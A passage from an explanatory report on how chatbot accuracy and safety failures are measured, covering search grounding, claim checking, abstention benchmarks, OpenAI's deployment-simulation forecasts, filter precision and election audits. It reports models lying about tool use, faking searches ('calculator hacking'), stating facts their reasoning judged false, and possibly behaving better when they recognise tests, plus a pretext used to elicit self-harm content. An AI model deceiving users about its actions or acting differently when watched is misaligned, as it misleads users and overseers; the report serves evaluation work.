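The most familiar check is a web search. The system first determines whether a question needs one. If so, a model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the system adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer with links to the pages. This directly addresses the birthday problem, because the model no longer has to produce the fact from its training alone.

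Search reduces hallucinations, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't change the incentive to guess when the results contain no clear answer. It also doesn't help with errors such as miscounted letters.

The pages themselves may be wrong. OpenAI lists the user's intent, relevance and recency among the factors that determine which results ChatGPT shows. Accuracy isn't on the list, though the list may be incomplete. A blog post called "How I gave up sugar and quit insulin" would be highly relevant to the woman's question about her father. Some people also publish pages to mislead chatbots.

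A reliable page may also fail to support the sentence that cites it. *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) cites research on early search chatbots in which nearly half of the generated sentences had no citation, and only about three-quarters of those with one had a citation that supported them. So roughly 40% of all the sentences had a supporting citation. These figures describe products from 2023 and can't be taken as the rate for ChatGPT today.

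The problem is hard for users to spot because a link looks like evidence even if they don't open it. ChatGPT also shows a sidebar of related sources, which can include pages the answer doesn't cite. A reader could easily assume that a long sidebar means many sources agree.

An operator can test citations automatically by giving a second model the sentence and the cited passage and asking whether the passage supports the sentence. This takes less work than checking the claim itself because it needs no new search. But it tests only whether the answer is faithful to its source, so an accurate summary of a blog post advising people to quit insulin would pass.

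Sometimes the search doesn't work. OpenAI gives its models tasks that normally need a search, disables the search tool, and counts how often they don't mention the problem in their final message. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

### One claim at a time

An answer can be mostly true and still contain a dangerous mistake. A checker can therefore split it into single claims and look for evidence on each. Suppose the woman gets this reply:

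*Type 1 diabetes is an autoimmune disease that destroys the insulin-making cells in the pancreas. Doctors in Toronto gave the first insulin injection to a patient with diabetes in 1922. If your father gives up sugar, he can stop taking insulin.*

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes is an autoimmune disease. | Supported |
| It destroys the cells that make insulin. | Supported |
| Those cells are in the pancreas. | Supported |
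| Doctors in Toronto gave the first insulin injection to a patient with diabetes. | Supported |
| They did so in 1922. | Supported |
| A person with type 1 diabetes who gives up sugar can stop taking insulin. | False |

Five of the six claims have support, so the answer scores 5/6, or 83%. That is a fairly high score, even though following the advice could kill the man. The score gives the year of the first injection the same weight as whether he needs insulin. Adding four more true claims about the history of diabetes would raise it to 90%.

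The splitting step can also introduce errors. The third sentence refers to "your father", and the checker has to infer from the conversation that he has type 1 diabetes. If it leaves this out and writes the claim as "A person who gives up sugar can stop taking insulin", it may mark the claim as supported based on pages about people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom do stop taking insulin after changing their diet.

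The best-known early version of this method is FActScore, from 2023, which checked claims against Wikipedia and was mainly used on biographies. In 2024, Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, which used Google Search instead and so could cover more subjects. Both were research tools for scoring models, not filters that checked a chatbot's answers before users saw them.

Some newer tests look for errors in a whole piece of work instead of averaging over its claims. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs one on legal tasks, Harvey LAB-AA, which it describes in the catalogue that accompanies *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Three automated judges grade each document, and the test also compares it with the source files. A document with one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Under that rule, the answer about insulin would score zero, which is a much better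 guide than an average to whether anyone should rely on it.

### Asking again, and asking another model

Another check, which needs no outside source, is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in the autumn. Anyone who saw all three answers would know that the model was guessing, but an ordinary user sees only one.

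SelfCheckGPT, another method from 2023, scores an answer by how well it agrees with other answers the model gives to the same question. This works well for random guesses but badly for errors the model has learned. If a model picked days of the year at random, three answers would agree only about once in 133,000 tries. But if it gives the same popular myth nine times out of ten, five answers will all repeat the myth 59% of the time. The system also has to recognize when differently worded answers mean the same thing, which usually takes another model.

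Researchers have also found signs of a model's uncertainty in its activations, the internal numbers that OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity classifiers monitor. Reading the activations would take much less computation than writing five answers, but it too would miss a myth that the model had learned with confidence.

A second model can instead act as a verifier. It receives the question and the answer, ideally with sources, and judges whether the answer is right. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, and the verifier flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It will catch 40 wrong answers and miss 10, but it will also flag about 48 right answers, so more than half of its flags will be mistaken.

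That example assumes a fairly good verifier. A verifier trained on much the same documents as the chatbot may have learned the same falsehoods. If it catches only 40% of the errors, 30 wrong answers will get through instead of 10. Augenstein and colleagues also list self-preference, the tendency of a model to favor text like its own, among the known weaknesses of automated evaluation. It may help to use a verifier from a different developer, or to give the verifier sources so it doesn't have to rely on memory.

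### What ChatGPT runs, and what full checking would cost

OpenAI describes many checks for prohibited content but few for accuracy. To help users judge accuracy, its page on transparency and moderation points to the links and sidebar that come with a search. The page doesn't mention any system that checks the claims in a finished answer before the user reads it.

OpenAI may have checks that it doesn't describe. Its models also do some checking before they reply, because reinforcement learning trains them to try different approaches and detect their mistakes. But the published evidence suggests that validation in an ordinary chat depends on the model's training, on search when the system uses it, and on users opening the linked sources.

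Cost is one likely reason. Suppose OpenAI checked every claim in its answers to requests for information and practical guidance. Such requests made up about half of messages in the 2025 usage study, so at 3 billion messages a day, OpenAI would have about 1.5 billion answers to check. At six claims per answer, that is 9 billion claims a day, or more than 100,000 a second.

OpenAI charges developers $2 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-6.2 Sol reads and $10 per million that it writes, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol is the cheaper of two models that OpenAI released in November. A check that involved reading 2,000 tokens of source text and writing 100 would cost half a cent. Nine billion such checks a day would cost $45 million, or about $16 billion a year, excluding the cost of any searches.

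OpenAI's own costs are surely below its list prices, and a small specialized verifier would cost even less. The system could also save its verdicts on common claims and reuse them. But even at a twentieth of the price, verification would cost around $800 million a year. By comparison, a small moderation filter such as GLiGuard could screen all 3 billion messages with roughly 140 chips.

Checking also takes time. A moderation filter can work on an answer as the model generates it, but a claim check needs at least a complete sentence and then has to find a source. The operator must either keep the user waiting or show the text first and correct it later. It would make more sense to check selectively, starting with subjects such as medicine, where errors do the most damage, and with answers where the model's confidence appears low.

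### Learning to say "I don't know"

Abstention, or declining to answer or admitting ignorance, adds almost no computation to a reply. A developer can train a model to abstain by penalizing wrong answers, as in the table of expected scores. Kalai and colleagues suggest auditing the result by giving the model different confidence thresholds. If a model answers only when it is at least 90% sure, at least 90% of those answers should be correct.

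The main current test of this ability is AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The present version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and they can't use search or other tools.

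The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis defines it as:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right. It doesn't measure how many questions the model fails to get right. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

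For some models, one can work out the share of all questions that they got wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining the published figures gives these approximate results:

| | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
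| Claude Opus 5.5 (max effort) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 4–5% | 38% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has the best net score of any model and also the highest hallucination rate in the table. It answers all but a few questions correctly, but gives wrong answers to more than half of the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra's share of correct answers was second only to Fable's, so it was presumably above Opus 5.5's 65%. If so, Astra answered at most about a fifth of all the questions wrongly, which is far below 59% but still a lot.

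The choice between Fable and Carbon depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Out of 100 questions, Fable gets about 21 more right than Carbon and about 8 more wrong. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable would be the obvious choice for a pub quiz. For the question about insulin, a wrong answer is much worse than "I don't know, ask his doctor", so it would be a large advantage that Carbon declines to answer more often.

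The gap between the Google models and the others suggests that developers can reduce guessing if they choose to, but that their models then give fewer useful answers. For example, Carbon answered ten percentage points more questions correctly than the earlier Argon, but its hallucination rate was 11%, up from Argon's 4%. The amount of reasoning also seems to matter, since Carbon's rate is only 4% at medium effort. A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%.

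OpenAI's record is uneven. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, GPT-6 Astra scored 50% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 59%. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous ones.

Artificial Analysis has also partly adopted the grading reform that Kalai and colleagues want. In its overall ranking of models, correct answers on AA-Omniscience carry 10% of the weight and avoiding hallucinations another 5%. Under these weights, a model with Carbon's results benefits from guessing only if the guess has a better than 58% chance of being right. But another 10% of the ranking comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions on which a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank.

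The test provides little evidence of how often ChatGPT misleads its users, because the questions are difficult and mostly in English, and the models can't look anything up, whereas ChatGPT often can. It is better evidence of what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, which still happens when a search finds nothing useful.

### Tests on conversations

Tests based on conversations come closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, with scoring guides written by physicians. A separate version, HealthBench Professional, covers questions from clinicians. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5.

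These scores include a correction for length, because a longer answer has more chances to mention something the physicians wanted to see. On the professional version, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so it lost about 3.5 points. Under the scoring guides, answers earn points for including important warnings, which a simple count of true claims doesn't measure. But the scores also reflect more than accuracy, so a score of 64.7 doesn't mean that 35% of the advice was false.

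OpenAI's most direct test of false answers uses ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing factual errors. The company removes identifying details, has the new model answer, and measures whether the reply contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, particularly at the fastest settings. It also warns that error rates on this test should be much higher than in normal use, because these conversations tend to produce hallucinations.

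The size of the improvement is less clear. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, tracked the hallucination rates in OpenAI's launch announcement, which probably come from this test. The rates started at 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, changed within hours to 2% and 9.4%, and then returned to the original figures. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the original figures and about a fifth in the changed ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card doesn't give the number of test items.

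OpenAI's selection of conversations also favors new models, because it chose each conversation for a mistake an earlier model made. A new model that was equally unreliable overall but made different mistakes would look better on this set, because the conversations weren't chosen for its failures. If some of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.6 Sol, this effect would explain part of Astra's lead over it.

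The test also depends on users noticing the errors, so it is likely to contain too few of the ones that people believe.

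## Failure rates in real conversations and what they add up to

Most of the tests described so far use questions chosen for their difficulty. Measuring how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use requires a representative sample of ordinary conversations, which only OpenAI has. In June 2026, the company published a method for forecasting failure rates from such a sample, along with a check of the forecasts' accuracy.

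### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes deployment simulation, a method OpenAI uses to forecast how often a new model's replies will fail. For example, a man might spend five messages complaining to ChatGPT about his sister, then ask it to write her a text. OpenAI takes the conversation up to that last request, discards the original reply, and has an unreleased model write another. GPT-5 Thinking, given written instructions for each kind of failure, then judges whether the new reply is abusive. OpenAI repeats this over a large random sample of conversations, and the share of replies that fail is its forecast. After the release, it uses the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compares the two rates.

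The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of failure, 11 of which are forbidden content, such as harassment, sexual content and help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are ways of misleading the user, such as inventing search results.

The sample excludes conversations from people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and those from Temporary Chats, business accounts, OpenAI's own staff and outside developers' apps. It also excludes conversations with attached files and covers only the "Thinking" models, which reason before they reply. People probably use Temporary Chats for things they would rather not have on record, so the sample may understate some failures.

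A model may behave better than usual when it recognizes a test, but simulated conversations are harder to recognize as tests than ordinary tests are. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in each of six groups of conventional tests.

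### How good the forecasts were

In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts that OpenAI uses in its system cards.

That comparison is slightly unfair to the older tests. Three of their six misses concern extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer on the test, so the score could not change. Without those three cases, the result is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 for the older tests. Extremist replies are also so rare that GPT-5.1's rate of 2 per 100,000 amounts to about four replies in a sample of 200,000.

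The forecasts also gave specific rates, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured rates on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of model and category. This mostly shows that the method can tell common failures from rare ones, and individual forecasts could still be far off. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

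The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 turns.

| | Previous model, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe replies on self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
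| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method accurately predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The measured rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. They suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies through a different software pipeline, a problem they have since fixed. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the real system.

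Deployment simulation predicted rates more accurately than a forecast of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on the overall score that the team had chosen in advance. Among the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8. Developers most want to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell beforehand which categories will have them.

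The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 in early March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20, after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two mistakes in the comparisons. Both corrections made their method look worse, which is some reason to trust the rest.

Failure rates also change while a single model is in use. For a typical category, they varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Changes in OpenAI's standing instructions to the model may explain part of this. Any published rate therefore applies only to the few weeks when it was measured.

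### The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI used deployment simulation to estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July 2026, would violate its content policies. It estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would violate the harassment policy, 0.07% would contain disallowed sexual content, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and 0.02% would contain disallowed mental health replies, down from 0.03%. In the research paper, the mental health category covers replies that go along with or worsen delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs.

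These rates measure the model's output before any filtering, and the sample excludes conversations with images. OpenAI grades the replies automatically with its own model, and because these failures are so rare, small grading errors can change the rates substantially. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 20,000, it would add 5 per 100,000, which is more than half of the harassment figure. If it missed subtle harassment, the figure would be too low. OpenAI concedes that the labels may be imprecise for rare behavior.

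OpenAI made large changes to its simulation between the two system cards and warns that they make comparisons between the cards unreliable. Taken at face value, the figures would mean that harassment fell by a factor of seven, from GPT-5.4's measured 63.4 to 8.6, while mental health failures rose fourfold, from 5.2 per 100,000 to about 20. The change in measurement is a more likely explanation than a large improvement on harassment alongside a large decline in handling delusions.

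### From a rate to a daily total

The United Nations University (UNU) gave a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for mid-2025. At that volume, even a rate of 8.6 per 100,000 means 215,000 harassing replies a day. At 5 billion messages a day, the rough estimate for the end of 2026, it means 430,000.

| | 2.5 billion turns a day | 5 billion turns a day |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment (8.6 per 100,000) | 215,000 | 430,000 |
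| Sexual content (0.07%) | 1.75 million | 3.5 million |
| Mental health (0.02%) | 500,000 | 1 million |

This is only an illustration, because it applies the forecast for one model to all ChatGPT use, including conversations the sample leaves out and turns other models handle.

Now suppose OpenAI put every reply through a harassment filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. On the smaller volume, the filter would catch 193,500 harassing replies and miss 21,500. It would also flag about 25 million harmless ones. With π for the share of turns that are harassing, the precision is:

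precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

This gives a precision of 0.77%, so about 129 of every 130 flags would be mistaken. Doubling the number of turns doubles all the counts but leaves the precision unchanged. If the filter blocked everything it flagged, someone who sent four messages a day would lose a harmless reply about once every 25 days.

For half of the flags to be right, the filter would have to flag as many harmless replies as harassing ones. Its false positive rate would then be:

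recall × π / (1 − π) = 0.9 × 0.000086 / 0.999914 ≈ 0.0077%

That is one harmless reply in about 13,000. For 90% precision, it would have to be one in about 116,000.

A filter might come closer to this target than its test scores suggest. Test sets are full of harmless items that look harmful, whereas much of the real traffic is requests for things like spreadsheet formulas and cover letters, which a filter is unlikely to misread. But the usual tests are far too small to show whether a filter meets the target. Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark has about 700 harmless items, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.14%, which is already 18 times the target.

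Operators can improve precision by running a slower, more thorough filter on only the replies that a fast one flags, as OpenAI does for biology and cybersecurity. Suppose the second filter also catches 90% of the harassing replies it checks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. At 2.5 billion turns, the pair would flag about 174,000 harassing replies and 250,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 41%. But recall would fall to 81%, so almost 41,000 harassing replies would get through, up from 21,500 with the first filter alone. The real precision would probably be lower, since the second filter is more likely than average to wrongly flag a harmless reply that the first one wrongly flagged.

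The right balance depends on what happens after a flag. A filter with 1% precision is useless for blocking replies or banning accounts, but it would be quite useful for selecting replies for a better filter to check. This all assumes that a filter exists. OpenAI hasn't described one that blocks harassment in private chats as it happens, so most of the 215,000 may reach the user.

### The same mistake, thousands of times

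When a thousand people ask ChatGPT the same question, they may all be asking the same model. If that model has learned a popular myth, it will give most of them the same wrong answer, even though its replies vary somewhat because it picks words partly at random and people phrase their questions differently. If they each asked a different doctor instead, some would still get bad answers, but the errors would differ.

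Calculator hacking is a real example of a fault that belongs to the model and so occurs wherever the model is used. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when OpenAI had that model continue old conversations from a public collection, the fault occurred at about the same rate as in current use. OpenAI saw none of it when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol. A fault that spreads with one release can disappear with another, whereas it would be harder to correct the same fault in a thousand doctors.

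A serious error can affect thousands of people a day and still be too rare to show up in the statistics. Suppose one turn in a million asks whether a person with type 1 diabetes can stop taking insulin, and the model wrongly says yes 60% of the time. At 5 billion turns a day, 3,000 people would get this answer daily, but the error would add only 0.06 per 100,000 to the overall failure rate. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000, or 0.5 per 100,000. A random sample of 700,000 turns, as large as the largest in the study, would probably not contain the error even once.

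Users also can't easily protect themselves by comparing the answers they get. If ChatGPT gives a woman a wrong answer about her father's insulin and repeats the mistake when her brother asks separately, the second answer will look like independent confirmation.

### What a count of failures leaves out

A count of violations doesn't show how severe each one is. OpenAI's harassment category covers abusive, hostile or threatening content aimed at a person or group, so a nasty joke about a colleague and a threat to a former partner can each count as one violation. OpenAI grades misbehavior by the coding agents its employees use on a severity scale from 0 to 4, but its forecasts for ChatGPT give only the rate in each category.

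The count also doesn't show who was affected. At 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 turns, an average user with four turns a day would get one about every eight years, but the failures surely aren't spread evenly. A man who wants a cruel text to send his sister may ask for ten versions, while most people never see one. If he sends it, the person harmed is his sister, who wasn't in the conversation.

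A count of misleading answers also doesn't show what people would have read otherwise. Suppose ChatGPT answers 100 million health questions a day and misleads people in 5% of cases, while the web pages they would have found instead mislead them in 8%. The count would be 5 million a day, even though ChatGPT misled 3 million fewer people than the web pages would have. If the percentages were reversed, it would have misled 3 million more. Finding out which case is true requires comparing ChatGPT with other sources, which can't be done with traffic data alone.

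### Users in distress

OpenAI has also estimated how many users are in a state where a bad reply could be especially dangerous. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the two groups were about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. If the 0.15% share has held, the first group would now be about 1.8 million people a week.

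These figures describe users' state of mind, not how many of them got a bad reply. But they show how an average over all turns can hide a problem in a small group. OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of messages, or 50 per 100,000, contained signs of suicidal thoughts. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies on self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 turns. If all of those replies were to messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, about 7% of such messages got an unsafe reply.

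That 7% could be far off, because the two figures come from different months and different models, and the definitions may not match. For mental health, the same calculation gives an impossible rate of 200%, because OpenAI's July forecast of bad replies, 0.02% of turns, is twice the 0.01% of messages in which it had found signs of psychosis or mania. Still, the rate among people at risk must be much higher than the overall rate, and it is more useful for judging whether ChatGPT is safe for them.

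### Child-safety reports and moderation counts

OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children receives these reports of suspected child sexual abuse and passes them to the police. The news site TechStory puts the number of OpenAI's reports at 75,027 for the first half of 2025 and 947 for the first half of 2024.

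The reports rose by 69% in the latest year, while ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled between February 2025 and February 2026. The 79-fold jump the year before is much too large to come from user growth alone, so what people could upload, or how OpenAI looked for it, probably changed as well.

These numbers don't measure how often the model fails, because they include material that users upload, and catching an illegal upload is a success for moderation. OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or content, plus supplemental reports, so the total isn't a count of separate offenders or images. The total may rise because abuse is growing or because detection is improving.

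OpenAI's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act need similarly careful reading. According to the company's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the figures cover ChatGPT and its search feature, custom chatbots, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. They count actions, and one piece of content can lead to several, such as removing a link and closing the account that shared it. Warnings to users are recorded as suspensions, so taking the labels literally would make OpenAI seem stricter than it is. The company received no orders from EU governments that year to remove illegal content or hand over information.

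The legal categories can also be misleading. In 2024, when OpenAI moderated content on its own initiative, it relied only on its terms and conditions. It considered whether content was illegal only if someone had reported it as illegal and it didn't break OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI could therefore report zero under "illegal content" even if it had acted on illegal material under those rules.

Counts of user reports depend on people bothering to report and on the company dealing with what they send. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's handling of reports in September 2025, using an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. Its researchers got harmful replies about self-harm and eating disorders, sometimes by saying the material was for a presentation, and reported them through OpenAI's form for EU users. They published the result as *OpenAI fails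 to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI may have reviewed some of the reports without replying. But people who hear nothing back are less likely to report the next problem, so the count would fall even if the chatbot did not improve.

### What outsiders can learn from public chat logs

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Volunteers got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. When Zhao, Ren and colleagues released the collection in *WildChat* (2024), they ran two automatic toxicity classifiers over it. At least one classifier flagged 6.6% of the chatbot's replies, but only 2.5% were flagged by both.

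Even the lower figure is far above the rate OpenAI reports for its recent models. For GPT-5.4, the rates for all 11 kinds of forbidden content add up to at most 0.31% of turns. Better models could explain some of the gap, and so could the volunteers, who could use the service anonymously and may have had unusual reasons for wanting anonymity. The two classifiers also measured toxicity in general, while OpenAI's grader checks for violations of OpenAI's rules, which allow some content that a toxicity classifier would flag.

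In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat could stand in for private data. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of its conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real traffic. The predictions were off by a factor of roughly three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. This is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a rare one, but not to check a company's published figure. When used to predict which of two GPT-5 models would fail less often, the WildChat test was right about 64% of the time in Williams and colleagues' analysis, compared with 50% for guessing.

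It did worst on failures involving tools and longer tasks, where the errors were about 37 times as large as in other categories. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the conversations contain no more than two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting, while people now use ChatGPT for much more than such short exchanges.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. An OpenAI model judged the replies, without a fixed list of failures to look for. The ranking agreed closely with one from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool, on the 11 models that appear in both. This is reassuring because the two tests use very different conversations, though both may partly measure general competence. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, acknowledge that their judge may favor OpenAI's models. The prompts are public, so an outside group could repeat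 the comparison with another company's judge.

### The missing rate for factual errors

No large provider appears to publish how often its chatbot makes factual errors in ordinary conversations. OpenAI's main factuality test uses only chats in which users had already spotted a mistake, so it can't measure that rate.

The "fabricated facts" category in deployment simulation, GPT-5.4's most common failure at 322 per 100,000, counts only statements that the model presents as true after indicating in its private reasoning that they aren't. It leaves out false statements that the model "believes", such as that a diabetic can stop taking insulin. OpenAI also says that its grader for this category is less precise than the others.

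The missing count of misleading answers could easily be larger than all the published counts. If half of 5 billion daily turns are requests for information or guidance, as in the 2025 usage study, and 1% of the answers contain a misleading error, that is 25 million misleading answers a day, or 58 times the estimate for harassment. The 1% is only an example, and the true rate could be much higher or lower.

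Cost doesn't explain the gap. Checking every answer would be extremely expensive, but estimating a rate takes only a sample. If 5% of answers contained an error, a random sample of 10,000 would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. Using a model to check six claims per answer, at half a cent per claim, would cost $300, plus the cost of searches.

The harder problem is that the checker also makes mistakes. The verifier in the earlier example, which caught 80% of wrong answers and flagged 5% of right ones, would report an error rate of 8.75% when the true rate was 5%. OpenAI could correct for this if it knew how often the checker goes wrong:

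true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Here that is (8.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), which gives the true 5%. To find the checker's recall and false positive rate, OpenAI would need experts to judge a sample of the same answers by hand, including many that the checker passed.

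## Outside audits of false and misleading answers

Much of the public evidence about how often chatbots give false answers comes from journalists, fact-checkers and campaign groups, who question the chatbots and check the answers. On American elections in 2026, the failure rates they report range from 0% to 90%, mostly because they built their tests differently.

### How an audit is built

Auditors choose their questions in different ways. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit's researchers took their questions word for word from Google's top autocomplete suggestions. This is a sensible way to find out what people want to know, although people may give ChatGPT much more detail about their situation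 than they type into Google. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used 55,393 trending searches to test AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Auditors who write their own questions can cover a subject more evenly, but they may favor questions they expect chatbots to get wrong.

Auditors also have to choose which version of the product to test. The easiest way to send thousands of questions is through the interface that companies provide for developers, but the model may then lack the public app's search tool, standing instructions and filters. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that testers who used developer interfaces in 2024 judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message. Meta replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public wouldn't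 use it for election questions, according to the Las Vegas Sun.

For *AI and Elections* (2026), researchers at States United, an American pro-democracy group, used the free version of ChatGPT without logging in, which is much closer to what a voter sees. Regular users may still see something different, since answers can vary from person to person, as Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

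The grading criteria can matter more than either of these choices. Forum AI, an evaluation company, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the answers therefore failed without getting a fact wrong. The newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, says the chatbots get it wrong "nearly every time", which is true only if a one-sided answer or a poor source counts as wrong.

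Finally, the auditor decides how hard to push. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, uses 15 ordinary questions and 5 adversarial ones for each of ten states. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, has used three kinds of prompt for each false claim. A neutral prompt asks whether the claim is true, a leading prompt assumes that it is, and a malicious prompt asks for a text that spreads it. The mix has a large effect on the overall rate, as this invented example shows:

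| Kind of prompt | Failure rate | Share of the audit | Share of real users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | one third | 97% |
| Leading | 15% | one third | 2% |
| Malicious | 75% | one third | 1% |
| **All prompts** | | **32% fail** | **6% fail** |

The chatbot behaves the same way in both columns. Readers can work out their own average only if the auditor publishes the rate for each kind of prompt, not just the 32%.

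### How to register and when to vote

By late October 2026, Innovating for the Public Good had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In its October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained a mistake that could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If the sample was spread evenly over the seven products, the other four (three from Google, plus Perplexity) averaged about 7%. Claude and Copilot have far fewer users than ChatGPT or Google, so the error rate for a typical voter who asked one of the seven was probably below 13.9%.

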